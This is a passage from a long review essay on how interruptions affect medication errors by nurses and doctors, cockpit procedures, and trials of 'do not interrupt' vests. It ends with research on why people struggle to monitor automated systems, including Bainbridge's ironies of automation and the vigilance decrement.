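| Night shift | 1.35 (1.16–1.57) | 1.53 (1.16–2.03) |

Experienced nurses made practically no more errors after a call on the day shift, but they did make more at night. This could reflect tiredness, lower staffing, or people ringing at night only when something is wrong. New nurses had higher ratios on both shifts. In Sydney, by contrast, experience gave no protection, but that comparison used nurses' overall error rates, while this one measures how much a call adds to them.

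Text messages were not associated with errors (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.92 to 1.02). AHRQ PSNet's *Association between mobile telephone interruptions and medication administration errors* (2020) reports the researchers' guess that this is because texts don't need an immediate response, or because nurses have grown used to them. The first explanation fits the memory-for-goals model well, since a nurse who hears a text arrive can finish her current step before she looks, whereas a ringing phone gives her only a few seconds.

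The result for texts is also good evidence that the calls themselves matter. If errors were more common after calls only because calls came when nurses were busy, one would expect errors to be more common after texts too. The evidence is not conclusive, because staff may call about urgent problems and text about routine ones.

The phone records show that a call came in, but not whether the nurse answered it or was preparing a drug at the time. Some attempts counted as interrupted therefore involved no interruption in the strict sense, which would make the effect of real interruptions look smaller. The scanner gives its alert before the patient receives the drug, so many of the recorded errors were probably near misses.

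### Anaesthesia nurses and airline pilots

Some observational studies describe interruptions in detail without measuring errors. Hölzing, Heilgenthal and colleagues (2026), in *Interruptions and multitasking in anaesthesia nursing*, observed 19 nurses at a German university hospital in 30 sessions of about an hour and a half. They counted an interruption only if an unplanned outside event made the nurse visibly stop work for at least two seconds. They recorded 177 interruptions, just under four an hour, which took up 3% to 4% of the time. Most involved communication, by phone or face to face.

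The average interruption lasted 36 seconds. Such interruptions take up little of the day but can still matter, since students in the laboratory lost their place after interruptions of less than five seconds.

Hölzing and colleagues asked the nurses after each session to rate its potential for error and their own stress from 0 to 10, instead of recording errors. Nurses who reported more stress also reported more potential for error. This is weak evidence about interruptions, because both ratings came from the same person at the same time, and someone who has had a bad morning will probably rate both high. Self-reports can also miss the effects of interruptions. In a simulator study described below, nurses with four times as many interruptions made twice as many clinical errors but did not rate their workload measurably higher.

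Pilots face a similar mixture of routine and interruption before take-off. Loukopoulos and colleagues studied 20 flights on one airline's Boeing 737s, with a single observer in the cockpit taking notes and timing events with a stopwatch. Before departure, each pilot works from memory through a fixed sequence of checks and settings, which the crew then confirm with a 13-item checklist. The whole sequence has more than 50 items, some of which involve several actions. Setting up the autopilot control panel, for example, takes ten.

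People preparing the aircraft kept coming to the cockpit while pilots did all this, though in theory pilots do it at a quiet moment. Loukopoulos and colleagues combine their observations into a typical example. A gate agent tells the captain about a problem with a passenger. The captain completes a couple more items before discussing it with the first officer, then returns to the sequence. A flight attendant delivers the final passenger count, and another reports a faulty seat, so the captain has to call maintenance and make sure somebody records the fault in the logbook.

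Other disruptions came from the work itself. The navigation system needs 5 to 17 minutes to align, so most pilots switched it on as soon as they boarded and did the neighbouring items at the same time, well before the rest of the sequence. Paperwork often arrived late, so the crew had to put off some settings or change them during taxi. Pilots also covered for each other, which made it harder to know who had done what. Under the memory-for-goals model, these disruptions should cause sequence errors because each step loses its usual reminder.

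A later Flight Safety Foundation article (2009) makes the same point about taxiing. Manuals and training present taxiing as a predictable sequence under the crew's control, but cockpit observers recorded repeated disruptions. Procedures that assume no interruptions are therefore poorly suited to normal flights.

The 2001 study does not show how often pilots make mistakes because of interruptions. Loukopoulos and colleagues cite safety audits in which 23% of crew errors happened before the aircraft left the ground, but this figure includes errors with other causes. They also note that the crews consistently managed to juggle their tasks. If pilots are often interrupted but rarely crash, they must be catching most of their errors, and the checklist is one way they do so.

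### Long tasks and busy shifts

A long task leaves more time for somebody to interrupt. If interruptions arrive at random at a steady rate, then

chance of at least one interruption = 1 − e^(−r × t),

where r is the number of interruptions per minute and t is the length of the task in minutes. At the 9.4 an hour that the emergency doctors had while prescribing, the chance is 14.5% for an order that takes one minute and 54.3% for one that takes five.

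Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted, and if they are also more prone to error, interruptions can look harmful even when they have no effect. In an invented example, half of all orders take one minute and have a 5% chance of an error, and the other half are complicated, take five minutes and have a 20% chance. Interruptions have no effect on either kind. Even so, 16.8% of interrupted orders would contain an error, compared with 10.2% of the others, because most interrupted orders are complicated. A researcher who didn't know how complicated each order was would conclude that interruptions increase errors by about 65%.

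The same bias affects measurements of time. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of doctors in which interrupted tasks seemed to take longer in total, but turned out to be shorter once the researchers corrected for this bias. The researchers speculated that doctors hurry to make up for lost time. Patient Safety Learning's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion* summarises a study of emergency doctors who may have cut interrupted tasks short or never returned to them. If so, counting errors in finished prescriptions would miss the prescriptions that interrupted doctors never wrote, which are among the worst effects of interruption.

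Interruptions and harm can also rise together because a unit is busy or its patients are very sick. A study of intensive care rounds, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Investigating the impact of intensive care unit interruptions on patient safety events* (2019), found more safety events when phones, pagers and computer alerts interrupted staff. But a deteriorating patient sets off more alerts and is also more likely to come to harm, so alerts and safety events would go together even if staff ignored every alert.

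Westbrook and colleagues (2010) report that the association between interruptions and medication errors did not depend on the hospital or the nurse's characteristics. This rules out the explanation that a few careless nurses happened to be interrupted often, but it doesn't account for how complicated each dose was or how busy the ward was at the time.

In the 2018 study, the researchers calculated the number of patients per doctor in the department for each prescription, weighted by urgency. Including this crowding score made little difference to the other estimates, so they left it out of the final model. Crowding is therefore unlikely to explain their result. The score can't show whether a doctor was dealing with an unusually difficult patient, but the final model did include the patient's age, which is a rough guide to complexity.

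### A test in a simulator

A controlled experiment avoids these problems. In *Interruptions to intensive care nurses and clinical errors and procedural failures*, Santomauro, Powell and colleagues (2021) had 70 intensive care nurses prepare and give drugs to a manikin in three linked scenarios. Half the nurses were interrupted once per scenario and the other half four times. Some interruptions came from an actor playing the team leader in person, and others came by phone or from a monitor alarm. The researchers told the nurses that the study was about workflow and communication.

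Nurses interrupted 12 times made 2.0 times as many clinical errors as nurses interrupted three times (interval 1.41 to 2.83) and 1.2 times as many procedural failures (1.05 to 1.37). One of the extra interruptions gave the first group an opportunity for error that the other group did not have, but the difference in clinical errors remained significant when the researchers excluded errors of that kind. As in Sydney, nurses with more experience had slightly more procedural failures.

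A doubling from three extra interruptions per scenario is an increase of about 26% per interruption, roughly twice the Sydney estimate. The larger effect isn't surprising, because Santomauro and colleagues deliberately made the interruptions disruptive and hard to postpone. For procedural failures, the increase per interruption is about 6%, half the Sydney estimate. One possible reason is that the Sydney observers recorded both failures and interruptions, and may have watched more closely after an interruption.

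The experiment shows that interruptions can cause clinical errors among trained nurses in realistic work, so the associations in real hospitals are unlikely to be due entirely to busy periods. But it had no group without interruptions, so it can't show whether the first interruption does any harm. The researchers also assigned nurses to the two groups alternately instead of at random, which is a weaker method because staff can predict the next assignment, though it probably made little difference here.

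### Observers and definitions

People may behave differently when somebody is watching. Nurses may check labels more carefully, and colleagues may hesitate to interrupt, both of which would make a ward look safer than it is. Comparisons between interrupted and uninterrupted doses are less affected because the observer is present for both, unless nurses who know the study's purpose take special care after an interruption. The emergency doctors knew only that the researchers were studying work patterns. The phone study had no observer present.

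Definitions of error differ so much that the overall rates can't be compared. At least one error occurred in 60% of the emergency doctors' orders, 25% of the Sydney doses and about 3% of the attempts in the children's unit. The first figure includes unapproved abbreviations, while the last depends largely on what a scanner can detect. Rates also depend on whether researchers count errors that people correct themselves. In *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, nurses corrected 68% of their own errors. In their simulator, Santomauro and colleagues found that nurses with more interruptions still made more errors when corrected errors were excluded.

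The October 2026 review of emergency departments by Klanjšek and colleagues covers 19 studies, but only the 2018 study of Sydney doctors measured errors directly. The review's direct evidence on error is therefore 208 prescribing errors, 27 of them clinical, from weekday shifts in a single department. The other studies measured things such as delays in assessing new patients, information lost at handover, stress and workload. Klanjšek and colleagues criticise several of these other studies for doing little to rule out other explanations.

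The review may slightly understate how much evidence exists. Its main search terms included "nurse", "stress" and "patient care", but not "error", "doctor" or "physician", so it could have missed some relevant studies. The reviewers also checked the reference lists of the studies they found, which makes it less likely that they overlooked a large body of research.

### Interruptions that prevent harm

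All of these studies count errors in the interrupted task, but an interruption's benefits usually appear elsewhere, often for another patient. Patient Safety Solutions' *Dang Those Cell Phones!* (2020) makes this criticism of the phone study, noting that many of the calls may have prevented harm to other patients in the unit.

If the calls account for the entire difference between the error rates of 3.1% and 3.7%, they cause one additional error for every 167 attempts that follow a call. Assuming one call before each of these attempts, the calls would do more good than harm if more than one in 167 prevented an equally serious error. That seems quite possible in intensive care, where a call may be about a patient who is getting worse, and where the scanner stops many of the errors that calls cause. But Bonafide and colleagues did not record what the calls were about, so nobody can say whether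 enough of them prevented errors.

In the operating theatre, Hölzing and colleagues note, a surgeon whose patient starts bleeding may ask a nurse to stop preparing a drug and help reposition the patient. The team also deliberately stops work before an operation to confirm the patient and the procedure. The researchers recorded these safety checks as a separate category of work so that they would not count as interruptions. In the cockpit, the flight attendant who reports a faulty seat disrupts the captain's checks but also tells the crew about a problem they have to deal with before departure.

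The emergency department studies also describe interruptions that redirected staff to a more urgent task or helped them coordinate a patient's care. Klanjšek and colleagues caution that these descriptions rely largely on clinicians' opinions, since there is no standard way to classify an interruption as helpful. A doctor may consider a question a nuisance even though the answer protects another doctor's patient. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to record what each interruption was about and follow what happened to both doctors' patients.

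## Trials of protecting workers from interruption

In 2011 the French health authority recommended that nurses wear a "do not interrupt" vest while preparing and giving medicines, although no randomised trial had tested one. At least three randomised trials have since tested ways to protect nurses from interruption. Two used a vest, and the third trained nurses to handle interruptions. Two of the three trials measured errors, and neither showed a fall. But the protection was modest, and the observational evidence implies that its benefit would have been far too small for trials of this size to detect.

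### A vest in Adelaide

In *Effectiveness of a ‘Do not interrupt’ bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned eight wards of a large teaching hospital to the intervention or to usual practice, four to each. The intervention combined a vest that nurses wore while giving medicines with workshops, ways of diverting interruptions, information for patients, and reminders such as posters. Observers watched 227 nurses give 4,781 doses.

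At the start of the trial, nurses had 57 interruptions per 100 doses, 88% of them unrelated to the dose they were handling. Unrelated interruptions fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses on the wards using vests and rose from 51 to 53 on the control wards, according to *Reducing interruptions during medication prescribing, preparation and administration* (McMullan, Raban and Westbrook, 2021), a briefing for an Australian government commission. After adjusting for ward type and how nurses gave the drugs, the researchers estimated the reduction at 15 per 100 doses.

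This is good evidence that the package reduced interruptions, though the vest's own contribution is unknown. The observers could see who was wearing a vest, which may have affected what they counted. The researchers describe the control wards as blinded, but Berdot and colleagues report that nurses there were aware of the vest. If they were, they may have become more careful about interruptions, which would make the package look less effective than it was.

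Nurses on the vest wards complained that the vests were hot, cumbersome and time-consuming. Only 48% of survey respondents said they would support making the package hospital policy, and only 39% of the nurses in the trial responded. The trial did not measure errors, so a hospital that adopted the vest on this evidence would be assuming that fewer interruptions mean fewer mistakes.

### The French trial

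Berdot and colleagues did measure errors. They enrolled 178 nurses in 29 units of four hospitals and randomly chose which units would have the vest and poster after an initial observation period without them.

| | Vest units, before | Vest units, with vest | Other units, first period | Other units, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 1,235 | 2,653 | 1,211 | 3,373 |
| Doses with an interruption | 13.4% | 15.0% | 23.8% | 20.8% |
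| Doses with an error | 4.9% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.2% |

During the second period, the error rate was 7.09% with the vest and 6.23% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.192, which is close to the result of simply comparing the two percentages. The results section gives 0.355, from a model that adjusts for the first period and for similarities within units. A rough 95% confidence interval for the second period, using the researchers' allowance for those similarities, runs from 0.9 percentage points fewer errors with the vest to 2.6 points more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit or a small harm is possible.

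In the second row of the table, 15.0% of doses had an interruption with the vest, compared with 20.8% elsewhere. This gap doesn't show that the vest reduced interruptions, because it was even wider before anyone wore one. Interruptions rose slightly in the vest units and fell slightly in the others, and the difference between these changes was not significant either. With only 29 units, chance can easily produce groups that differ at the start. The vest units also began with fewer errors and fewer patients per round.

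Because interruptions did not fall in the French trial, it is a fair test of the vest but a poor test of whether reducing interruptions reduces errors. One reason they did not fall may be that there were fewer to remove. The units without vests had about 26 interruptions per 100 doses during the second period, less than half the initial rate in Adelaide. Another possible reason is that the French nurses had no instructions on how to respond when interrupted, while the Adelaide package included ways to divert the person interrupting.

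Of the 29 nurses who answered a survey about the vest, 27 agreed that interruptions lead to medication errors, but 16 thought the vest was not useful. Eight believed it made people interrupt them more.

### Training nurses to manage interruptions

Johnson, Langdon and colleagues (2019) tried to change how nurses respond to interruptions. Their trial covered eight wards in Sydney, four of which received a 20-minute online module. It taught strategies such as blocking, simulated their use, and included a discussion with nurse leaders about ward culture. The researchers observed 402 medication events before the training and 404 afterwards. McMullan and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups in interruptions or clinical errors.

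No randomised trial has both reduced interruptions and measured the effect on errors. The Adelaide trial reduced interruptions but did not measure errors, and the other two trials did not reduce interruptions.

### How large a benefit to expect

Suppose that the Adelaide package had also reduced errors. The Sydney drug rounds in *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity* suggest how much to expect, since each interruption there went with about 12.7% more clinical errors. The package removed 15 interruptions per 100 doses, or 0.15 per dose, so

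expected fall in errors = 0.15 × 12.7% ≈ 1.9%.

This is a relative fall. If 25% of doses contain a clinical error, the rate would drop to about 24.5%. To see whether a trial could detect this, one can use a standard formula for comparing two percentages:

doses needed in each group = 10.5 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the error rate without protection and q is the rate with it. The 10.5 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of doses needed. The table applies the formula to the fall the French researchers planned for and to a 1.9% fall from each of two starting rates.

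| Error rate without protection | Error rate with protection | Relative fall | Doses needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 4.1% | 45% | about 990 |
| 25.0% | 24.52% | 1.9% | about 170,000 |
| 6.23% | 6.11% | 1.9% | about 840,000 |

The first row reproduces the French calculation, which gave a total of 1,979 doses. Berdot and colleagues then multiplied this by 1.86, because doses in the same unit or by the same nurse tend to resemble each other. The other rows would need a similar increase. The French researchers observed 6,026 doses in the trial's second period, well over their target but a tiny fraction of what detecting a 1.9% fall would require. The training trial was smaller still, with perhaps 200 events in each group after the training, so it could reliably detect only about a halving of a 25% error rate.

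The French researchers took the 45% target from a study of barcode scanning, in which a machine checks the drug. They acknowledge that a vest is not a barrier to errors in the same way. Their own data show that the target was unrealistic. In the units without vests, only 52 of the 210 doses with an error had been interrupted. Even if interruptions caused the errors in all 52, a vest that stopped every interruption would have prevented errors in only about a quarter of the 210 doses, unless an interruption during one dose also leads to mistakes with the next.

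The estimate of 1.9% could easily be wrong. The simulator experiment with intensive care nurses implies an increase of about 26% per interruption, which would double the expected fall to about 4%. A trial would still need some 40,000 doses in each group to detect a fall of that size. But the French results imply almost no benefit. In the second period, 6.9% of interrupted doses and 6.5% of uninterrupted ones contained an error, and the researchers found no association between interruptions and errors in their own analysis.

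The effect of a restriction may also depend on which interruptions it removes. If errors rise only after several interruptions, as the raw Sydney counts suggest, preventing a third interruption avoids more errors than preventing the first. A ward might then prevent more errors by stepping in when a nurse keeps being interrupted during a round than by using vests that slightly reduce interruptions for everyone.

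A benefit too small to detect may still be worth having. A fall from 25% to 24.5% means about one fewer clinical error for every 210 doses, so a ward that gives 400 doses a day would avoid about two errors a day, most of them minor. That would easily justify the cost of a poster, but the case is weaker for a hot vest that nurses dislike and workshops that the hospital has to keep repeating.

### Remedies that change the task

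A hospital can also accept interruptions and make them less likely to cause errors. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* tested this approach in a simulated chemotherapy clinic in Toronto. Eighteen nurses first worked with and without interruptions. About two months later, 19 nurses faced the same interruptions, but with remedies that the researchers and nurses from the unit had developed together.

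The remedies for checking drugs included a transparent booth around the computer, a fixed order of checks, and software that required the nurse to complete each check and showed which were done. Nurses injecting a drug slowly by hand had a timer with a coloured area that shrank as time passed. To protect nurses programming infusion pumps, the researchers marked out a no-interruption zone with a light that came on when a nurse stepped in, attached reminder signs, and asked nurses to say the settings aloud. Nurses also read out the patient's details when checking an armband.

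The table gives the percentage of nurses who made an error. In the first five tasks, the researchers planted a mistake for the nurse to find, such as a syringe that held 5 millilitres too little.

| Task | No interruption | Interruptions | Interruptions with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the drug's name | 17% | 33% | 21% |
| Check the dose | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| Check the volume in a syringe | 50% | 89% | 58% |
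| Check the volume set on a portable pump | 56% | 94% | 58% |
| Check the patient's identity | 39% | 33% | 32% |
| Inject a drug at the right speed | 44% | 89% | 32% |
| Program a pump and start the infusion | 0% | 39% | 5% |

Interruptions significantly increased errors in four tasks: the two volume checks, the injection and the pump programming. In all four, fewer nurses made errors with the remedies, and each improvement was significant in the published tests. The evidence for the syringe check is weaker than its p-value of 0.038 suggests, because that value matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether the remedies help. With a two-sided test, the p-value is about 0.06, but the other three improvements remain significant.

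The most striking result was for injections, where nurses who had a timer did better with interruptions than the first group had done without them, although the two groups were different people. To inject a drug over six to ten minutes, a nurse has to remember when she started and work out how much time has passed, and the timer does both for her. This fits the laboratory finding that people cope better when the display shows how far they have got. All the nurses used the timer, and it is cheap.

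Speaking aloud was less successful. Nurses did it in 74% of armband checks but missed the wrong name about as often as before. They spoke the pump settings aloud only 53% of the time, so other remedies may well explain much of the improvement with the pumps. Prakash and colleagues suggest that routine checks become automatic, and that a machine such as a barcode scanner would do them better than a nurse trying to stay alert.

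These results come from staff at one clinic, tested soon after half an hour of training, and the planted mistakes were far more common than real ones. The researchers tested most remedies in groups, so it is hard to know which ones worked. They also kept the interruptions the same throughout, so the actors interrupted despite the booth and the warning light, which might have deterred people in a real clinic. The experiment therefore supports helping nurses cope with interruptions, but provides little evidence about preventing them.

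### What the reviews found

The evidence looked more encouraging before the randomised trials. In *Are interventions to reduce interruptions and errors during medication administration effective?*, Raban and Westbrook (2013) found ten studies, nine of which simply compared a ward before and after a change. Four studies reported a significant fall in interruptions and one reported a significant rise. Only three measured errors, and all three reported large falls. In one, the error rate fell from 16.6% of doses to 2.0% a year later.

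Those three studies belonged to the same nursing leadership project, in which wards introduced several safety measures at once, many of them unrelated to interruptions. The observers were nurses from the same hospitals who were involved in the changes, so they had an interest in a good result. None of the studies had a control group to account for other changes that can occur in a hospital over a year. Raban and Westbrook concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify widespread adoption, but they did not want hospitals to dismiss the idea before better trials had tested it.

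McMullan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion eight years later. By then there were 28 studies, but 24 still had no control group and only two were randomised. Of the seven studies that tested whether a change in errors was statistically significant, five found a reduction. The briefing appeared a month before the French trial.

*Quiet Please! Drug Round Tabards*, a before-and-after study by Verweij and colleagues, reported some of the most favourable results. Nurses on three Dutch wards wore a tabard, a sleeveless overgarment, and four months later interruptions had fallen by 75% and errors by 66%. According to Berdot and colleagues, the most common errors were failing to identify the patient, giving a drug at the wrong time and recording it wrongly, none of which the French trial counted. A tabard might remind a nurse to follow the procedure even if it doesn't keep anyone away, which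 could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

Patient Safety Solutions describes a study of cardiac units that included a comparison unit. Two units introduced protective measures. In one, interruptions fell from 23% to 4% and medication errors from 11% to 3%. In the other, avoidable interruptions fell but total interruptions did not change.

Drops in error rates this large are hard to attribute to fewer interruptions. At the Sydney rate, removing 19 interruptions per 100 doses would reduce errors by about 2.4%, but the cardiac unit's error rate fell by 73%. Something else probably improved at the same time, because a safety campaign usually draws attention to errors in general. Some units may also have started a campaign after an unusually bad period and would have improved anyway. It is less likely that interruptions are many times more harmful than the Sydney study suggests.

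The most recent review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025), covers more than protection from interruption. It combined 14 studies of various measures, including training, barcode scanners and electronic records, and found that overall they reduced the odds of an error by 30% (odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.97). The group that includes vests, which the review calls low-resource ward-based interventions, had an odds ratio of 0.57, but this result was not significant (confidence interval 0.29 to 1.09).

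Even that figure is weak evidence about interruptions. Of the four studies in the group, one concerned feedback on doses for patients with kidney problems and another concerned how staff arranged a medicine cart. The other two were the French trial and the Dutch tabard study. The review lists the tabard study with an odds ratio of 0.00, which would mean that the tabards eliminated nearly all errors, but the study reported a 66% fall. The other three studies average an odds ratio of roughly 0.9. The results also vary so much that an average means little. The review attributes 97% of the variation in this group to real differences between studies, not to chance.

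### Why the vests achieved so little

Poor compliance does not explain the French result, because nurses wore the vest for 90% of the doses that observers watched. They may have worn it less when nobody was watching, but the errors in the trial come from the observed doses. Compliance is probably a bigger problem after a trial ends. Patient Safety Solutions describes a hospital where nurses resisted wearing lighted lanyards and the no-interruption zone gradually went back to its old state, so staff needed repeated reminders.

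A vest works only if other people comply with the request printed on it. The vests used in France had the words on the back, so a colleague approaching from the front would have seen a blue jacket and no message. Raban and Westbrook describe a European programme after which patients interrupted nurses less, but other staff interrupted them more and total interruptions rose. A separate medication room depends less on cooperation, but it protects nurses only until they take the drug to the bedside. Hong and Lee found that about half of the interruptions during medication work happened in the preparation area, and they cite a study in which separate medication rooms significantly reduced interruptions.

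A vest also cannot stop a nurse from breaking off by herself, as she must when a drug is missing from the trolley and she has to go and find it. In the French survey, 59% of nurses named missing drugs or equipment as a frequent source of interruption. Better stocking would help more with this than a poster would. Trials may miss other breaks of this kind altogether. The French definition of an interruption covered only responses to something external, so a nurse who remembered another job and left to do it would not have counted as interrupted.

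Some of the remaining interruptions are necessary. In Adelaide, about 12% concerned the medication itself, and some of the others may have helped other patients, like the phone calls in the children's intensive care unit. AHRQ PSNet summarises a study in which alerts to nurses outside patients' rooms were more likely to be beneficial. Vests may also deter patients who need help. Berdot and colleagues cite a study in which patients said red tabards discouraged them from telling nurses about urgent needs. In 2011 a British hospital withdrew its "do not disturb" vests after newspapers suggested they were a message to patients not to bother the nurses, although many nurses thought the vests improved safety.

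The most important reason is probably that most errors have causes other than interruption. In the second period of the French trial, 322 of the 398 doses with an error had no interruption. The most common error was giving the drug in the wrong form, such as a tablet when the doctor had ordered a capsule. This can happen without an interruption if the ward stocks only tablets. Measures that catch errors regardless of cause could therefore prevent more of them. In an American emergency department that Eze and colleagues include, the error rate fell from 2.96% to 0.76% after barcode scanning began. However, that was another before-and-after study, and compliance is also a problem with scanning. In four Dutch hospitals, nurses worked around the scanning procedure in 63% of administrations.

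### Surgery and anaesthesia

The three randomised trials covered nurses giving medicines on hospital wards, so they don't show whether quiet periods work in an operating theatre. There are reasons to expect a better result there. A medication round can last an hour or more and passes through a public space, whereas the start of an anaesthetic happens behind a closed door and, like a landing, is short and has a fairly clear beginning and end. Theatre staff also work as a team, so they can agree on a rule and remind each other of it.

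There may also be more interruptions to remove. Hölzing and colleagues observed anaesthesia nurses who were interrupted just under four times an hour. If these interruptions came at random, about half of all ten-minute periods would contain at least one. But the estimate of 12.7% per interruption comes from ward nurses, and applying it to someone anaesthetising a patient would be a guess. A trial would need to count errors as well as noise or conversations, because a measure can reduce noise or conversations while its effect on errors remains unknown, as happened in Adelaide.

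Theatre staff must also be able to warn each other, so a quiet period would have to ban only irrelevant talk, as the aviation rule does.

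## Why monitoring automation is hard: theory and experiments

Unlike the nurses in the hospital trials, who were busy with their hands, someone who supervises a machine may have nothing to do for hours and then have to notice a fault and deal with it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can therefore make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest, including the faults that nobody foresaw.

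### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants. When experienced operators move a process to a new level by hand, they need only a few actions and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may be a beginner again. Such an operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, when the process needs unusual actions and it is hard to tell whether a bad reading comes from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

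Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly can't do this. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

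Bainbridge thought that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it, so an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can copy numbers without thinking about them. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If it keeps opening a valve wider to make up for a leak, the level in the tank looks normal until the valve can open no further.

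If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check those decisions by working them out independently and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That is too strong as a general claim, because a person can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. For example, a pilot can see that the aircraft is descending when it should be level without reproducing the autopilot's calculations.

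*Ironies of Automation* is an argument illustrated with examples, so it gives no estimate of how much skill people lose or how many faults they miss. As Bainbridge acknowledged, it also applies less to machines that can safely shut themselves down. It is most persuasive about systems such as aircraft, which someone has to keep under control after a failure. For these systems, Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

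### Mackworth's clock test

The half-hour limit came from research by Norman Mackworth. In 1943 the British authorities asked him to find out why radar operators on aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his test. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. During a two-hour watch, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. This decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a watch is called the vigilance decrement.

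Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement, while urging people to pay attention had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). The kind of call that makes a nurse lose her place in a procedure could therefore restore a watcher's performance. In another early experiment, people watched a similar clock and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Over time they missed more double steps and reacted more slowly to the light, but 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

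These results favour short breaks, which improve detection afterwards. But a real machine keeps running while its supervisor is on the telephone, so problems may be missed unless somebody else takes over the watch.

The decrement is also less universal than the classic curve suggests. Hemmerich and colleagues note that the curve fits groups well but rarely fits individuals, and that some studies find no decline. In one such study, people reading mammograms did not get worse at detecting signs of cancer. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement results from forcing people to keep an artificial watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that it also appears in realistic studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring.

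### Worse detection or fewer reports

A watcher may miss a signal because it has become harder to tell from the background, or because the watcher has become less willing to report doubtful cases. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A person's willingness to report depends on the criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before they respond. In an invented example, a watcher's hit rate falls from 80% to 60%.

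| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| End, if the watcher has become more cautious | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 |
| End, if the watcher has become less sensitive | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |

Only false alarms can distinguish growing caution from a loss of sensitivity, and many vigilance tasks produce hardly any. If a watcher makes no false alarms at the start, growing caution can reduce only the hits, and the formula will wrongly show a loss of sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) made this criticism. Fraulini (2017) answered it in defence of the older view that watching uses up mental resources and reduces sensitivity.

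The disagreement goes back to 1963, when two research teams reached opposite conclusions. In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. But a 1995 review of 42 studies, described by Klein and Feltmate, found that sensitivity fell in most of the 138 experimental conditions.

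More recent experiments vary the strength of the signal. People who have become more cautious miss weak signals but still report obvious ones, while people whose attention has lapsed miss obvious ones too. Using this method, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) found evidence of greater caution, lower sensitivity and more lapses in 99 young adults. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) attributed the decline to caution, lapses and guessing, but not to sensitivity. However, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) found a loss of sensitivity, which was smaller when people received regular feedback.

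The evidence is therefore stronger for caution and lapses of attention than for a loss of sensitivity. Caution and lapses need different remedies. An employer can make watchers less cautious by telling them that false alarms are acceptable, but this won't help someone who is thinking about something else. That person needs a signal that attracts attention, such as a sound.

### Tired, bored or thinking about something else

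Psychologists also disagree about why performance declines, and their theories make different predictions about side activity. Resource theory holds that monitoring is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them, so a second task should make the decline worse. In support of the theory, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, used questionnaires about workload and stress to argue that monitoring takes effort. Other studies found a steeper decline when the task was more demanding or people had slept too little.

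Underload theory attributes the decline to boredom, which makes people stop engaging with the task and lets their minds wander. If so, a second task could help by keeping them occupied. Studies have found that people have more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and that they performed better when researchers made the task more varied or engaging.

The questionnaires are inconclusive, because resisting boredom can also be tiring. The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain with resource theory, since a call seems unlikely to restore much mental energy. Also hard to explain are two recent studies, described by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, in which greater motivation or interest reduced both the decline in performance and the increase in mind-wandering or use of other media. A defender of resource theory could reply that people keep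 a reserve that they use only when it seems worthwhile.

Two other theories assume that resources stay constant. According to the resource-control account, the mind wanders by default, and people gradually lose the control that keeps it on the task. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (Hemmerich et al., 2022) reports that control and detection decline together, but that the correlation between the two declines is fairly small. The opportunity-cost account proposes that people unconsciously compare the value of continuing to watch with the value of doing or thinking about something else. When nothing happens on the display, watching seems less and less worthwhile.

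Some researchers combine overload and underload in an inverted U, with the best performance at a moderate workload. One study that Hemmerich and colleagues describe found a pronounced decline with low and high mental load but none with an intermediate load. Another study did not replicate this result. Researchers can also use an inverted U to explain almost any result afterwards, unless they define moderate load in advance.

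### Why people miss rare faults

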